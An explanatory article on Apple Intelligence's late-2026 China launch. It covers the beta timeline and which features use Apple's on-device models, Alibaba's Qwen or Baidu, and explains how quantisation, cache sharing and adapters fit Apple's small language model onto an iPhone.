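# How Apple Intelligence in China Divides Work Between Apple's On-Device Models and Alibaba's Qwen

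## What did Apple release in China in November 2026?

On 4 November 2026, Apple opened Apple Intelligence to testing in mainland China, more than two years after first announcing it. Apple Intelligence, called Apple 智能 in China, is a set of generative AI features for Apple's phones, tablets and computers. The features do jobs such as summarising email, translating phone calls and removing strangers from photographs, mostly inside apps that people already use. The Chinese version uses Apple's own models, which run on the iPhone. If the user agrees, it also sends certain requests to servers running Qwen, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

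### Apple Intelligence, Siri and Qwen

Features of this kind rely on a foundation model, a large general model that a developer trains once and then adapts to many tasks. A single language model can shorten an email, correct the grammar of a letter and suggest a reply to a message, because each task involves producing suitable new text from the text the model receives.

An AI model can run on the phone or on a server. An on-device model is stored on the phone and runs on its chip, so the user's words or pictures don't have to leave the phone. But it has to be small enough to fit into the phone's memory alongside everything else that is running, and smaller models generally hold less knowledge and do worse on long or difficult tasks. A server-side model runs in a data centre. It can be many times larger, and its owner can replace it without changing anything on the phone, but the request has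 to travel over the internet, and whoever runs the server receives it.

Apple has used both on-device and server models outside China. According to a February press release (Apple, 2025), many of the models run entirely on the device, and requests that need larger ones go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own server system, which is designed so that Apple cannot read what users send. In June 2025, Apple also gave outside developers access to the on-device foundation model for use in their own apps.

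Siri is Apple's assistant, which answers spoken requests. It is much older than Apple Intelligence, which improved its language skills and, outside China, let it pass some questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Qwen (千问) is the name of both Alibaba's family of AI models and the consumer app built on them. *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), an article from the technology site ifanr (爱范儿), compares Qwen's role in the Chinese version to ChatGPT's role abroad, which is a good first approximation.

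### From the announcement to the December release

Apple first showed Apple Intelligence in June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developer conference, and launched it in the United States that October. Forecasts of a Chinese launch were repeatedly wrong. In mid-2025, when Apple had already picked Alibaba as its Chinese partner, AppleInsider's *Alibaba announces upgraded Qwen3 AI model compatible with Apple platforms* relayed a rumour that the features would arrive with iOS 18.6, that summer's update to the iPhone's operating system, but they did not. Nearly eighteen months after the American launch, iPhone users in China reported that the features had appeared on their phones. 9to5Mac first covered this as the official launch, then corrected the story to say that, according to the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman, Apple had switched the features on by mistake and soon withdrew them.

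The real launch began in the autumn of 2026, after Chinese regulators approved it. On 15 October, Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, told 爱范儿 during a visit to Shanghai that Apple had permission to offer a first group of core features. Apple made the formal announcement on its Chinese website on 31 October, Beijing time. According to TechNode's *Apple confirms Qwen integration for China AI rollout* (2026), testing would start on 4 November and the wider release would come in December with iOS 27.3. Apple also confirmed that users could reach Qwen through Siri, Writing Tools (the system menu for working on text) and Visual Intelligence (which works with camera images).

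American reports date both events a day earlier because of the time difference. MacRumors' *Apple Seeds First iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) is dated 3 November, when it was already early morning on the 4th in Beijing. This first version was a developer beta, an unfinished build that lets registered developers test their apps. They install it by opting in under Software Update in the phone's settings. Developers in China with a suitable iPhone could then switch on Apple Intelligence, as TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) reported that day.

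Apple released the second and third developer betas in November. The third came out on 30 November (1 December in Beijing), two weeks after the second, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). Apple released the third public beta, which is open to people who are not developers, on 1 December. AppleInsider judged it close to the final version in *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026).

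As of 6 December 2026, iOS 27.3 had not shipped, and Apple Intelligence in mainland China was still in testing. Apple had promised a release in December but had given no exact date. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) guessed 11 to 14 December, because the equivalent updates in the previous three years had all come out on the 11th or 12th. Early on 8 December, Beijing time, Apple issued a release candidate, the build that becomes the final version unless testers find a serious fault. *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026), from the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), expected the public release the following week, slightly later than Gizchina's guess.

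### The first batch of features

Apple's announcement listed fifteen features, along with some changes to Siri. The fullest copy of the list is in 3DM's *国行Apple智能官宣落地 接入阿里千问11月4日开启测试* (2026), an article on a Chinese games site that follows the press release closely. Grouped by where a user would meet them, the features are these:

| Where | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Messages, FaceTime and Phone | Use Live Translation for texts and calls, and for face-to-face speech with suitable AirPods |
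| Wherever there is text to edit | Rewrite, proofread or summarise it with Writing Tools |
| Camera | Find out about nearby objects and places with Visual Intelligence |
| Photos | Remove an unwanted object with Clean Up; search for a photo or video by describing it; make a "memory" film from a description |
| Keyboard | Create a custom emoji, or Genmoji, from a text description |
| Mail | See urgent messages first; summarise an email or a long thread; pick a suggested reply (also in Messages) |
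| Notifications | Read summaries on the lock screen; see the most urgent items at the top; silence everything that can wait |
| Notes and Phone | Get summaries of transcribed recordings and calls |

Live Translation covers only certain languages. Translating face-to-face conversation requires AirPods 5, AirPods 4 with active noise cancellation, AirPods Pro 2 or later, or AirPods Max 2, according to 凤凰网's *国行Apple智能来了！能用哪些功能，哪些手机可升级，一文看懂* (2026). The earphones must have the latest firmware and be paired with an iPhone that has Apple Intelligence switched on. In Messages, the other person can be using an Android phone, 爱范儿 notes, because translation also works over SMS and its newer replacement, RCS.

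Siri gets a new look, with a band of light around the edge of the screen, and users can now type to it as well as speak. Apple says it follows hesitant or muddled phrasing better than before and keeps track of context between requests. Users can also ask questions about photos, PDFs and presentations, as 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026) reported when the beta opened.

None of this would be new to iPhone owners in the United States, who also have several features that China did not get. The largest omission is Siri AI, the chatbot-like successor to Siri that Apple announced in June 2026. Apple's China announcement explicitly excluded it, along with the other new Apple Intelligence features from the June conference. Two weeks before the China announcement, ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that China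 would not get Image Playground, Apple's picture-making app, or the newer version of Genmoji. Apple's list is consistent with that report, since it omits Image Playground and includes Genmoji without specifying a version.

Chinese reviewers described the features in broadly similar terms. According to the October guide on 凤凰网, each one saves effort at a single point, and none has Siri carry a task through several apps. The guide predicted that people would use notification summaries, translation and Clean Up the most. 爱范儿 wrote that the features were one or two years old but that the underlying models had improved a good deal since. In *牵手阿里千问，苹果智能即将登陆中国市场 迟到两年多，能否借AI撬动换机需求*, the business reporter 王 (2026) compared the features with what Chinese phone makers already offered. Honor, for instance, advertises an assistant that can work through tasks of more than a hundred steps.

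### Who can use it

The features require an iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max, an iPhone 16 or later model, an iPhone Air, or an iPhone Duo, Apple's folding phone. The requirement is the same in other countries. 爱范儿 attributes the exclusion of older models to memory, as one would expect for a system that has to hold its models on the phone. The ordinary iPhone 15 is excluded, although it went on sale alongside the 15 Pro.

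People who already own a phone on the list get the release as a software update. It may give others a reason to buy a new phone, though 王 questions how strong that reason is. Phone shipments in China fell 10% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, to the lowest third-quarter level since 2012, according to figures 王 cites from the research firm Counterpoint.

凤凰网 reported when the release candidate came out that users also have to set both the phone and Siri to Simplified Chinese or English. This requirement is separate from the list of languages that Live Translation supports.

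The rules about region are more complicated, because they decide which version of Apple Intelligence a phone gets. By 爱范儿's account, a phone gets the mainland Chinese version if any one of these is true:

- The owner bought the phone in mainland China.
- The user is in mainland China and has signed in with an Apple account whose billing address is there.
- The user is in mainland China and has not signed in to any Apple account.

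The first condition is the broadest because it applies regardless of location or account. Someone who buys an iPhone in Shanghai and moves to Paris keeps the Chinese version, even with a French account. The second covers people in China who bought their phones abroad but use a Chinese account. A German tourist in Beijing with a German phone and a German account meets none of the three conditions, so by these rules the Chinese version does not apply.

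A phone that has the Chinese version keeps it when its owner takes it out of the country, and 爱范儿 makes no exception for phones that got it only because of their location at the time. It is less clear what happens if the owner of such a phone later switches to a foreign account. 爱范儿 says it learned these rules itself, and it published them on the day of the announcement, before anyone outside Apple could test them on a phone.

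The release covers only the iPhone. Apple says that support for its other platforms will follow once it has the necessary approvals, but it has given no date for the iPad or the Mac. When Chinese regulators cleared Apple Intelligence for the iPhone, Alibaba said that Qwen would also be part of it on iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*.

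## Which features use Apple's models, and which use Qwen?

Apple's models handle most of the first batch of features, including translation, photo editing, summaries, suggested replies and custom emoji. Qwen does only part of the work in Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. In Writing Tools, Apple's model rewrites, proofreads and summarises existing text, while Qwen writes new text. In Visual Intelligence, Qwen answers questions about an image, but the Chinese search firm Baidu is the default for finding similar images.

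### The evidence for each assignment

Apple's announcement is the best source on which features use which company's models. In the copy on 3DM, Apple says its own generative models run Apple Intelligence and gives five examples: Live Translation, Writing Tools (for rewriting, proofreading and summarising), Visual Intelligence, Clean Up and Genmoji. It then describes Qwen as an addition to some Apple Intelligence features.

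Most of what is known about where the models run comes from a single publisher. 爱范儿's *iPhone 国行 AI 真的来了，千问成为 Siri 新搭档* (2026) reported that Apple's part of the first batch of features runs entirely on the phone and that Qwen runs on servers. APPSO, 爱范儿's sister publication covering AI, tried the beta when it opened, and DoNews' *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能* relayed APPSO's findings. Agreement between sister publications is weaker evidence than agreement between independent outlets.

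In the table, "firm" means Apple has said whose model a feature uses. "Reported" means journalists or testers have said which model it uses or where the model runs. "Inferred" means the assignment follows from a claim about the whole batch of features, or from how such a service normally works.

| Feature | Model | Evidence for the model | Where it runs | Evidence for the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
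| Live Translation | Apple | Firm: Apple's announcement | iPhone | Reported: 爱范儿 |
| Writing Tools: rewrite, proofread, summarise | Apple | Firm: Apple's announcement | iPhone | Reported: 爱范儿 |
| Writing Tools: new text with Compose with Qwen | Qwen | Firm: Apple's announcement | Server | Reported: 爱范儿 |
| Writing Tools: new images with Compose with Qwen | Alibaba, exact model unclear | Reported: DoNews | Server | Inferred |
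| Visual Intelligence: Ask | Qwen | Firm: Apple's announcement; testers matched it to the button | Server | Reported: 爱范儿 |
| Visual Intelligence: Search | Baidu by default | Reported: testers, in DoNews | Server | Inferred |
| Visual Intelligence: Translate | Unknown | None | Unknown | None |
| Clean Up | Apple | Firm: Apple's announcement | iPhone | Reported: 爱范儿 |
| Genmoji | Apple | Firm: Apple's announcement | iPhone | Inferred |
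| Photos: search by description; memory films | Apple | Inferred | iPhone | Inferred |
| Mail: urgent messages first; summaries; suggested replies (also in Messages) | Apple | Inferred | iPhone | Inferred |
| Notifications: summaries; urgent items first; Reduce Interruptions | Apple | Inferred | iPhone | Inferred |
| Notes and Phone: summaries of transcripts | Apple | Inferred | iPhone | Inferred |
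| Siri: typed requests, hesitant phrasing, context | Apple | Inferred | iPhone | Inferred |
| Siri: harder requests | Qwen | Firm: Apple's announcement | Server | Reported: 爱范儿 |
| Siri: questions about photos, PDFs and presentations | Qwen | Firm: Apple's announcement | Server | Reported: 爱范儿 |

It is fairly safe to infer that Apple's own models handle the mail, notification, photo search and transcript features. Apple ends its five examples with "and more" and names the three places where Qwen works, so its own models presumably do the rest. The inferences about where these features run are weaker because they depend on 爱范儿's general claim.

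### Editing and composing in Writing Tools

Apple divides the work in Writing Tools between its own tools and Qwen. According to 凤凰网's *苹果智能将登陆中国* (2026), Apple's tools rewrite, proofread and summarise text that the user has entered, and Qwen's Compose option produces original content. The options that DoNews lists for Apple's tools include making the tone friendly, formal or concise, and turning a passage into key points, a list or a table. With Compose, the user types an instruction and Qwen generates the requested content.

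In practice, the two models' jobs overlap. In one of APPSO's examples for Compose, a user asks Qwen to turn a blunt complaint to a manager into a tactful report. The complaint says this month's targets are impossible and demands more people or less work, and the report has to keep that demand. 爱范儿 gives the example of rewriting a personal introduction as a classical poem with five characters to a line. Both examples start from existing text, so the distinction between existing and new text describes the menu better than the tasks. Someone who wants a politer email could use either company's model. If 爱范儿 is right about where Apple's model runs, only Compose would send the draft to a server.

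Apple's models also create new content, such as Genmoji images and short suggested replies. Apple lists suggested replies without mentioning Qwen.

Compose can also make pictures, according to both 爱范儿 and DoNews. Apple's phrase for the iPhone version, "original content", doesn't specify whether that includes images, but Apple mentioned them explicitly in a guide for Mac users that it put online in August. Reuters reporter Baptista wrote on 8 August 2026 that, according to the guide, Writing Tools could use Qwen to create text or images from a description. The guide was online only briefly, according to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026), and Apple had published no equivalent for the iPhone. The guide is good evidence of what Apple intended Compose to do, but it doesn't describe the iPhone beta.

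Compose's images may come from a different Alibaba model, and the obvious candidate is Tongyi Wanxiang, the company's family of image-generating models. 爱范儿 reported that in late September the notes on the network-access licences of several Chinese iPhone models came to include three AI registration numbers, for Apple Intelligence, Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen's longer Chinese name) and Tongyi Wanxiang. The licences do not connect Wanxiang to any particular feature.

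In China, Apple Intelligence generates emoji with Apple's model, but Image Playground is missing, so users who want an illustration have to use Alibaba's model.

### The three buttons in Visual Intelligence

Visual Intelligence in the beta has Ask, Translate and Search buttons, according to DoNews. Ask uses Qwen to answer questions about whatever the camera is pointed at, such as which dishes on an English menu suit someone who doesn't eat seafood.

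Search looks for pictures similar to the one in the camera. By default, it uses Baidu's image search service, 百度识图. If the phone has another app that supports visual search, such as the shopping app Dewu (得物), the user can see that app's results as well.

The model behind Translate is unknown. DoNews describes the button as useful for foreign menus, road signs and product labels, but doesn't name a model. 爱范儿 introduces Qwen and Baidu as additions to Visual Intelligence, then mentions translating, reading aloud and summarising text in the same sentence. That could mean that Qwen does those jobs, or only that Visual Intelligence does. My guess is that Apple could plausibly supply the model, since its Live Translation feature already translates on the phone.

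It is also unclear what Apple's own models contribute to Visual Intelligence. Apple includes the feature among its five examples, yet the testers found that one button uses Qwen and another uses Baidu. Apple's share might be Translate, or some recognition before the user presses a button. 爱范儿 writes that the feature can quickly identify objects, restaurants and landmarks, but doesn't specify which company does what. Qwen's role is well established, while the evidence for Baidu's comes from press reports and testing.

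### Siri's own answers and Qwen's

凤凰网 mentions questions about photos and documents in the same sentence as Siri's use of Qwen. Baptista's account of the Mac guide is clearer and lists photo and document analysis among the tasks Siri can give to Qwen. So when a user asks Siri about a PDF, Qwen analyzes it.

Siri handles the simpler requests. In an example from DoNews, a user asks for an alarm at seven, changes it to half past eight and adds a label, all in a single request, and Siri works out what the user finally wants. APPSO found that Siri could answer simple questions itself, while requests about shopping, sending a parcel or planning a trip could involve Qwen.

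The claim that Apple's models do the simpler part is an inference, because Apple reports that Siri's understanding has improved but doesn't name the model responsible. The boundary between simple and hard is also vague. 爱范儿 and DoNews give examples, such as a three-day trip to Kunming, but no general rule.

### Does all of Apple's part run on the phone?

爱范儿 states flatly that it does. The October guide on 凤凰网, which the consumer-technology site 极果 wrote, is more cautious. It says Apple has not explained which steps inside Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence go to Qwen and which go to its own models, how the work divides between phone and cloud, or where data is processed. The guide advises users to watch for permission prompts before giving the system a medical record, a contract or a chat history.

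These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because 极果 relied on Apple's press release while 爱范儿 had other information. 爱范儿 had spoken to Tim Cook two weeks before its report, and it cited "relevant channels" for the detail that Apple uses several Qwen models and doesn't tie itself to one version. According to 爱范儿, Apple also said that it does not receive or store personal data from the on-device features and cannot access it. So 爱范儿 may well know something that the press release left out. But it is the only publisher to have made the full claim, and it doesn't cite a document in which Apple makes it.

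爱范儿's evidence is more specific for some features than for others. It reports separately that Clean Up doesn't need to upload anything to the cloud and that Live Translation runs entirely on the device. It also mentions writing when describing the features that keep personal data off Apple's servers. For Genmoji, mail, notifications and transcripts, it gives only a general statement about the whole group of features.

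The official registration is consistent with 爱范儿's account. In July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates generative AI services, announced the filing of seven on-device smartphone services. Apple Intelligence was among them, along with models from Huawei and OPPO, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026). But a filing covers a whole service, so it doesn't show where a particular feature runs.

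During APPSO's testing, its iPhone 16 Pro became noticeably hot at normal room temperature, especially when the testers used AI features continuously. Running models on the phone could explain the heat, but so could unfinished software. Trying each of Apple's features in flight mode would be a better test, because any feature that still worked would have to be running on the device. APPSO did not report trying this.

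Outside China, Apple's system has a layer between its on-device models and outside models, called Private Cloud Compute, which runs on Apple's servers. If 爱范儿 is right, the first Chinese release lacks this layer, so a request too large for Apple's model on the phone can only go to Qwen, if the user chooses to send it. If any of Apple's features needs a server, for example to summarise a very long email thread, the Chinese system must include an Apple server that none of these accounts describes.

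### How earlier predictions turned out

In 2025, the press expected Baidu to have a larger role. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, drawing on a Bloomberg report from that February, predicted that Apple would keep its own models on the device and that Alibaba would add a layer to remove material the government objected to. Apple's Chinese iCloud partner would support the features that needed servers, and Baidu would run Visual Intelligence.

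The prediction about Apple's on-device models was correct, but Baidu became the default for one button, and Qwen handles questions about images. Alibaba's role is also much more visible than a filter's would be, since users now choose Qwen by name. Apple's announcement doesn't mention a filter, but there could still be one.

In June 2025, Alibaba adapted its Qwen3 models for MLX, Apple's software for running AI models on its own chips, AppleInsider reported. This release contributed to the expectation that Qwen would run on Apple devices. But MLX is a tool for developers, and a model that works with it can run on Apple hardware without being part of Apple Intelligence.

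The primary system in the beta is Apple's. Alibaba also has a part in the beta, and Baidu has a smaller one. The CAC's announcement in July 2026 had prompted new predictions about the companies' roles. Lovejoy's *Apple reaches agreement with Chinese government on Apple Intelligence rollout* quoted a Reuters report in which an unnamed source expected Apple to incorporate capabilities from both Baidu's and Alibaba's models. MacTrast's *Chinese Regulators Finally Approve Apple Intelligence*, also citing Reuters, said that Alibaba was building the primary system and Baidu was contributing on a smaller scale. The passage Lovejoy quotes supports only the first of these claims.

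爱范儿 reports that Apple customised its on-device models for users in mainland China, so Apple did not have to use another company's models throughout. Techlicious' *China clears Apple Intelligence for launch on iPhones* says that Apple could not extend its US models to Chinese iPhones. This may be true in the narrow sense that Apple customised the on-device models instead of using the US versions unchanged.

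Another claim from July, that a compressed version of Qwen would run on the iPhone itself, has no traceable original source. According to TechNode, Alibaba promised that users could reach Qwen "without switching between apps", but this doesn't indicate where Qwen would run. 爱范儿 later reported that Qwen's part relies on server-side models, which is evidence against the claim.

The August reports were more accurate. PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market*, again citing Reuters, reported that Apple had trained a model for China with Alibaba's support and would not depend on another company's language model. The Mac guide published that month described the same optional uses of Qwen in Siri and Writing Tools that the iPhone now has. In October, Bloomberg added that text generation tools would be limited, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December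 With iOS 27.3*. If Bloomberg meant Apple's own tools, the forecast was right, because they edit text and suggest short replies, while Qwen handles longer original writing.

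## How does Apple's language model run on an iPhone?

Rewriting, proofreading, summaries and suggested replies probably depend on one language model with about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Apple compresses such a model to about an eighth of its original size so that it fits in the phone's memory alongside other apps, then adds small components that specialise it for each task. A model of this size can edit text that the user supplies, but it can store little general knowledge, so a larger model on a server is better suited to open-ended questions.

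### Which model is in the Chinese beta?

Apple has not disclosed which generation of its models the Chinese beta uses. The best documented is the 2025 generation, which Apple describes in the technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). In June 2026, Apple announced a third generation, built in collaboration with Google. It includes AFM 3 Core, which has three billion parameters, like its predecessor, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion and requires Apple's most capable chips.

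The Chinese model may differ from all of these, since 爱范儿 and others reported that Apple had customised or trained it for China. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) also reported that code in the fifth beta of iOS 27 pointed to a separate Chinese version of Apple Intelligence. These reports do not establish whether Apple gave an existing model extra training or trained a new one from scratch. When 爱范儿 tested the beta, it called the release the "first version" of Apple Intelligence from 2024, but it was judging the features, which can run on a newer model.

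The 2025 report is still the best guide to how the Chinese model is likely to work, because it explains the compression in detail and describes a model the same size as AFM 3 Core. If the Chinese model is a different size, its memory needs will differ roughly in proportion.

The model is a separate download. City News Service reported that when Apple switched the features on by mistake in March 2026, some users in China downloaded the model before Apple revoked their access.

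### Fitting three billion parameters into memory

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word, part of a word or, in Chinese, often one or two characters. Its parameters, also called weights, hold what it has learned, from grammar to facts. A model of this type uses almost all of its parameters to produce each token, so they have to stay in the phone's working memory. Reading them from storage each time would be far too slow.

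Developers commonly use 16 bits to store each parameter, so three billion parameters take up 48 billion bits, or 6 GB. The supported iPhones appear to have at least 8 GB of memory. Covebase's *Apple Foundation Models*, a page on a small third-party site, gives that as the minimum for the 2025 model. On an 8 GB phone, the uncompressed model would leave only 2 GB for the operating system and every open app.

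Apple reduces the memory the model needs through quantisation, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. The phone version of the 2025 model uses two bits for most parameters, so each of these can take only four values. The table shows the effect on memory.

| Bits per parameter | Possible values | Memory for 3 billion parameters | Share of an 8 GB phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 6 GB | 75% |
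| 4 | 16 | 1.5 GB | 19% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 GB | 9% |

The real total is somewhat higher than 0.75 GB because Apple uses four bits per parameter for the embedding table, which turns each of the model's 150,000 possible tokens into numbers the network can process. If that table held a tenth of the parameters, the total would be about 0.83 GB. Tasks involving pictures also need an image encoder with another 300 million parameters.

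Rounding a finished model this coarsely would normally do it serious damage. Apple therefore uses quantisation-aware training, in which the model practises with rounded weights while it is still learning. For each weight, the training software does the following:

1. It divides the weight by a scaling factor.
2. It replaces the result with the nearest of four levels: −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5.
3. It multiplies that level by the scaling factor to get the rounded weight.

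Suppose the scaling factor is 0.02. A weight of 0.013 becomes 0.65 after division, which rounds to the nearest level, 0.5. Multiplying by the scaling factor gives a rounded weight of 0.01. A weight of 0.07 becomes 3.5, which is above the highest level, 1.5, so it is stored as 1.5 and becomes 0.03. A larger scaling factor would preserve the large weight better but make small weights harder to distinguish. Apple's software learns a suitable factor for each group of weights during training.

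The model makes its predictions with the rounded weights, and the software uses the errors to adjust a more precise copy of them. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the software can't measure whether the change helped. Apple uses a standard workaround called a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustment. Apple also found that training was smoother with its four evenly balanced levels than with −2, −1, 0 and 1.

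Compression still reduces quality somewhat. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports that the model's score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and from 85.1 to 82.3 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. An article on the same model by Apple (2025) instead describes a 1.5% improvement on MMLU and a drop of about 4.6% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Apple first published that article before the paper and later updated the article's figures, so the MMLU figure may describe an earlier version of the model. The paper is the better source because it gives the scores before and after compression.

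AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, which would take up 5 GB even at two bits each, so Apple keeps the full model in the phone's flash storage rather than in memory. For each request, the software loads only the parts it predicts the request will need, between one and four billion parameters at a time. Apple uses this model for features such as more expressive voices and more accurate dictation. The model is unlikely to be part of the Chinese beta, which excludes the Apple Intelligence features announced in June 2026.

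### Sharing the attention cache

The model also needs memory that grows with the length of the text. Language models use attention to relate each token to earlier ones, for example to connect "it" with "the draft" two sentences before. Each layer of the network normally calculates two sets of numbers for every token: a key, which is used to calculate how relevant that token is, and a value, which contains the information to pass on. The phone saves these in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

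Apple split the layers of its 2025 model into two blocks in a ratio of five to three. The first block calculates keys and values in the usual way, while the second reuses those from the first block's final layer. The second block therefore needs no cache of its own, which reduces the memory used to cache keys and values by 37.5%.

Sharing the cache also shortens the wait before the first word appears. The model has to read the whole input before it writes anything, mainly to fill the cache. The second block adds nothing to the cache, so the phone can skip it while reading, which cuts the wait by about 37.5%. This helps most with tasks such as summarising a long email, where the model reads much more than it writes.

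Apple also stores each cached number in eight bits. Together, sharing and eight-bit storage reduce the cache to about 31% of the size of an unshared 16-bit cache.

Apple trained the model on sequences of up to 65,000 tokens. Writing Tools may not be able to summarise a document that long on an iPhone, because the cache has to share the phone's memory with everything else.

### One base model, several adapters

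Apple keeps one base model and adds adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust its behaviour for a particular task. A separate model for each task would waste memory, since four models of 0.75 GB would take up 3 GB. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists summarising, proofreading, replying to email and answering questions among the tasks that use adapters.

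Apple uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights. LoRA leaves a grid unchanged and trains only two much narrower grids, which the software multiplies together to get a correction that it adds to the original. For example, a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 contains about 4.2 million weights. With a width, or "rank", of 32, as in Apple's toolkit for outside developers, the two narrow grids contain about 131,000 weights in total, or 3% as many.

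When a user selects a paragraph and taps Proofread, the phone would combine the base model with the proofreading adapter, read the paragraph into the cache and write the corrected version one token at a time. For a summary, it would keep the base model and load a different adapter. Adapters also recover some of the quality lost in compression, because Apple trains them after compressing the base model.

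An adapter works only with the version of the base model it was trained for, so Apple tells developers to train a new one whenever the base model changes. If Apple altered the base model's weights for China, it probably had to retrain the adapters for Chinese users.

Other software checks what goes into the model. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple uses separate guardrail models, with training specific to each language, to intercept harmful requests. Apple may also list particular terms for special handling, so that a slur, for example, may trigger a warning in Writing Tools. When Writing Tools declines to rewrite a passage, one of these checks may be the cause, rather than a limit of the language model.

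### Why editing suits a small model

The main drawback of a small model is that it stores less knowledge. At two bits per parameter, everything the model has learned about grammar, style, facts and more than a dozen languages has to fit into less than a gigabyte. Apple makes better use of this space with distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. For the last tenth of its initial training, the 2025 model learned partly from the predictions of a larger "teacher" network. This improved the small model, but Apple still warns developers that it is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

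In Apple's own tests, the uncompressed on-device model scored 67.85 on MMLU, while Qwen-3-235B, a large Alibaba model from 2025, scored 87.52. On the multilingual version of the test, they scored 60.60 and 82.95. The results show how much better a model with far more parameters can do on questions that require knowledge. Apple has not said whether the Chinese release uses Qwen-3-235B.

Long inputs and long chains of reasoning are also harder to handle on a phone. A long document needs a larger cache. Reasoning through a difficult problem can require thousands of intermediate tokens, each taking time and battery power. A small model is also more likely to make an early mistake that spoils the later steps.

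Editing avoids most of these problems because the user supplies the facts. Making an email about Thursday's meeting more formal requires knowledge of how formal emails sound, but no facts about the meeting beyond those in the email. The user can also check the result against the original. Summarizing is similar, although the model can still leave out an important point or attribute a statement to the wrong person. A suggested reply is short, and most of the information it requires is in the message it answers.

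A request such as "Plan three days in Kunming" contains almost none of the information needed for a good answer, so the model must have learned it in training or look it up. A small model that hasn't learned which sights are close together may produce a fluent itinerary that wastes half a day on travel.

Model size only partly explains why Apple gives original writing to Qwen. In the 2025 report, Apple lists "generating creative content" among the tasks at which its on-device model excels, along with summarising and short dialogue. That model could presumably draft a birthday message or a simple email. A larger model has a clearer advantage when the text is long or depends on outside facts.

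### How the model performs in Apple's evaluations

Apple compared the 2025 model with other small models on three automated tests. The Qwen models in the table are small ones that developers can download, not the server-side models that answer requests in the Chinese beta. MMMLU is the multilingual version of MMLU.

| Test | Apple on-device | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Gemma-3-4B (Google) | Gemma-3n-E4B (Google) |
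|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.85 | 66.37 | 75.10 | 62.81 | 57.84 |
| MMMLU | 60.60 | 56.53 | 66.52 | 56.71 | 50.93 |
| MGSM | 74.91 | 64.80 | 82.97 | 74.74 | 77.77 |

On all three tests, Apple's model beat the older Qwen but lost to the newer, larger one. According to the report, Apple's model also beat Gemma-3n-E4B on MGSM, but the report's table shows Gemma with the higher score.

These scores overstate the quality of the version that runs on phones. The MMLU result matches Apple's reported score for the model before compression. After compression, the model scored 64.4 on MMLU, below Qwen-2.5-3B's 66.37. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Apple, since the other models would probably also lose quality if compressed to two bits.

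None of these tests measures whether the model writes natural Chinese, but Apple's human evaluations come closer. Graders compared answers from two models side by side and chose the one they preferred. The prompts included rewriting, summarising, brainstorming and answering questions. For languages other than American English, graders also considered whether an answer would sound native to a local user, and they could flag unnatural phrases. Apple used the compressed version of its model in some of the comparisons.

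Apple reported that its on-device model performed favourably against Qwen-2.5-3B in all the languages tested, but claimed that the model was competitive with Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B only in English. 9to5Mac's *Apple just gave developers access to its new local AI models* described the results a little more favourably, noting that Apple's model slightly outperformed Gemma-3-4B in some multilingual evaluations.

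Apple tested Simplified Chinese but published only an average score for a group of languages that also included Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Spanish, Japanese and Korean. The result for Chinese could be higher or lower than that average.

Apple tried to improve its models in languages other than English. Late in the initial training, it raised the share of multilingual data from 8% to 30%. It also tested them with prompts written by native speakers, because its graders found translated prompts unnatural. But English still made up 80% of the data in the later training, which teaches the models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

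Apple reported that its in-house graders preferred answers from the 2026 model, AFM 3 Core, on 45.6% of text prompts and answers from its predecessor on 23.3%. They presumably had no preference on the remaining 31%. Apple again combined the results for Chinese with those for seven other languages, and it didn't compare AFM 3 Core with any current Qwen model.

It is uncertain how well either set of results predicts the quality of the Chinese beta. Extra training for China could have improved the model's Chinese and could also have changed the model in ways these evaluations didn't measure.

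### Tests of rewriting and summarising in Chinese

In one of two early tests of the beta by 爱范儿, the tester gave Writing Tools a blunt message about a late proposal. The message said that the proposal had been due on Friday and it was now Monday, asked why it had not arrived, and told the recipient to deal with it quickly. The tester chose the "friendly" style, the gentlest available, but found that the rewritten message still sounded stiff.

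Apple's graders could flag this kind of fault as unnatural phrasing. It matters more in a message like this than in a factual summary, because the sender already has the right information and only needs help with the tone. But one message is too little evidence to judge the whole feature, and the test can't show whether the stiffness comes from the model's size, its training data or the adapter for friendly writing.

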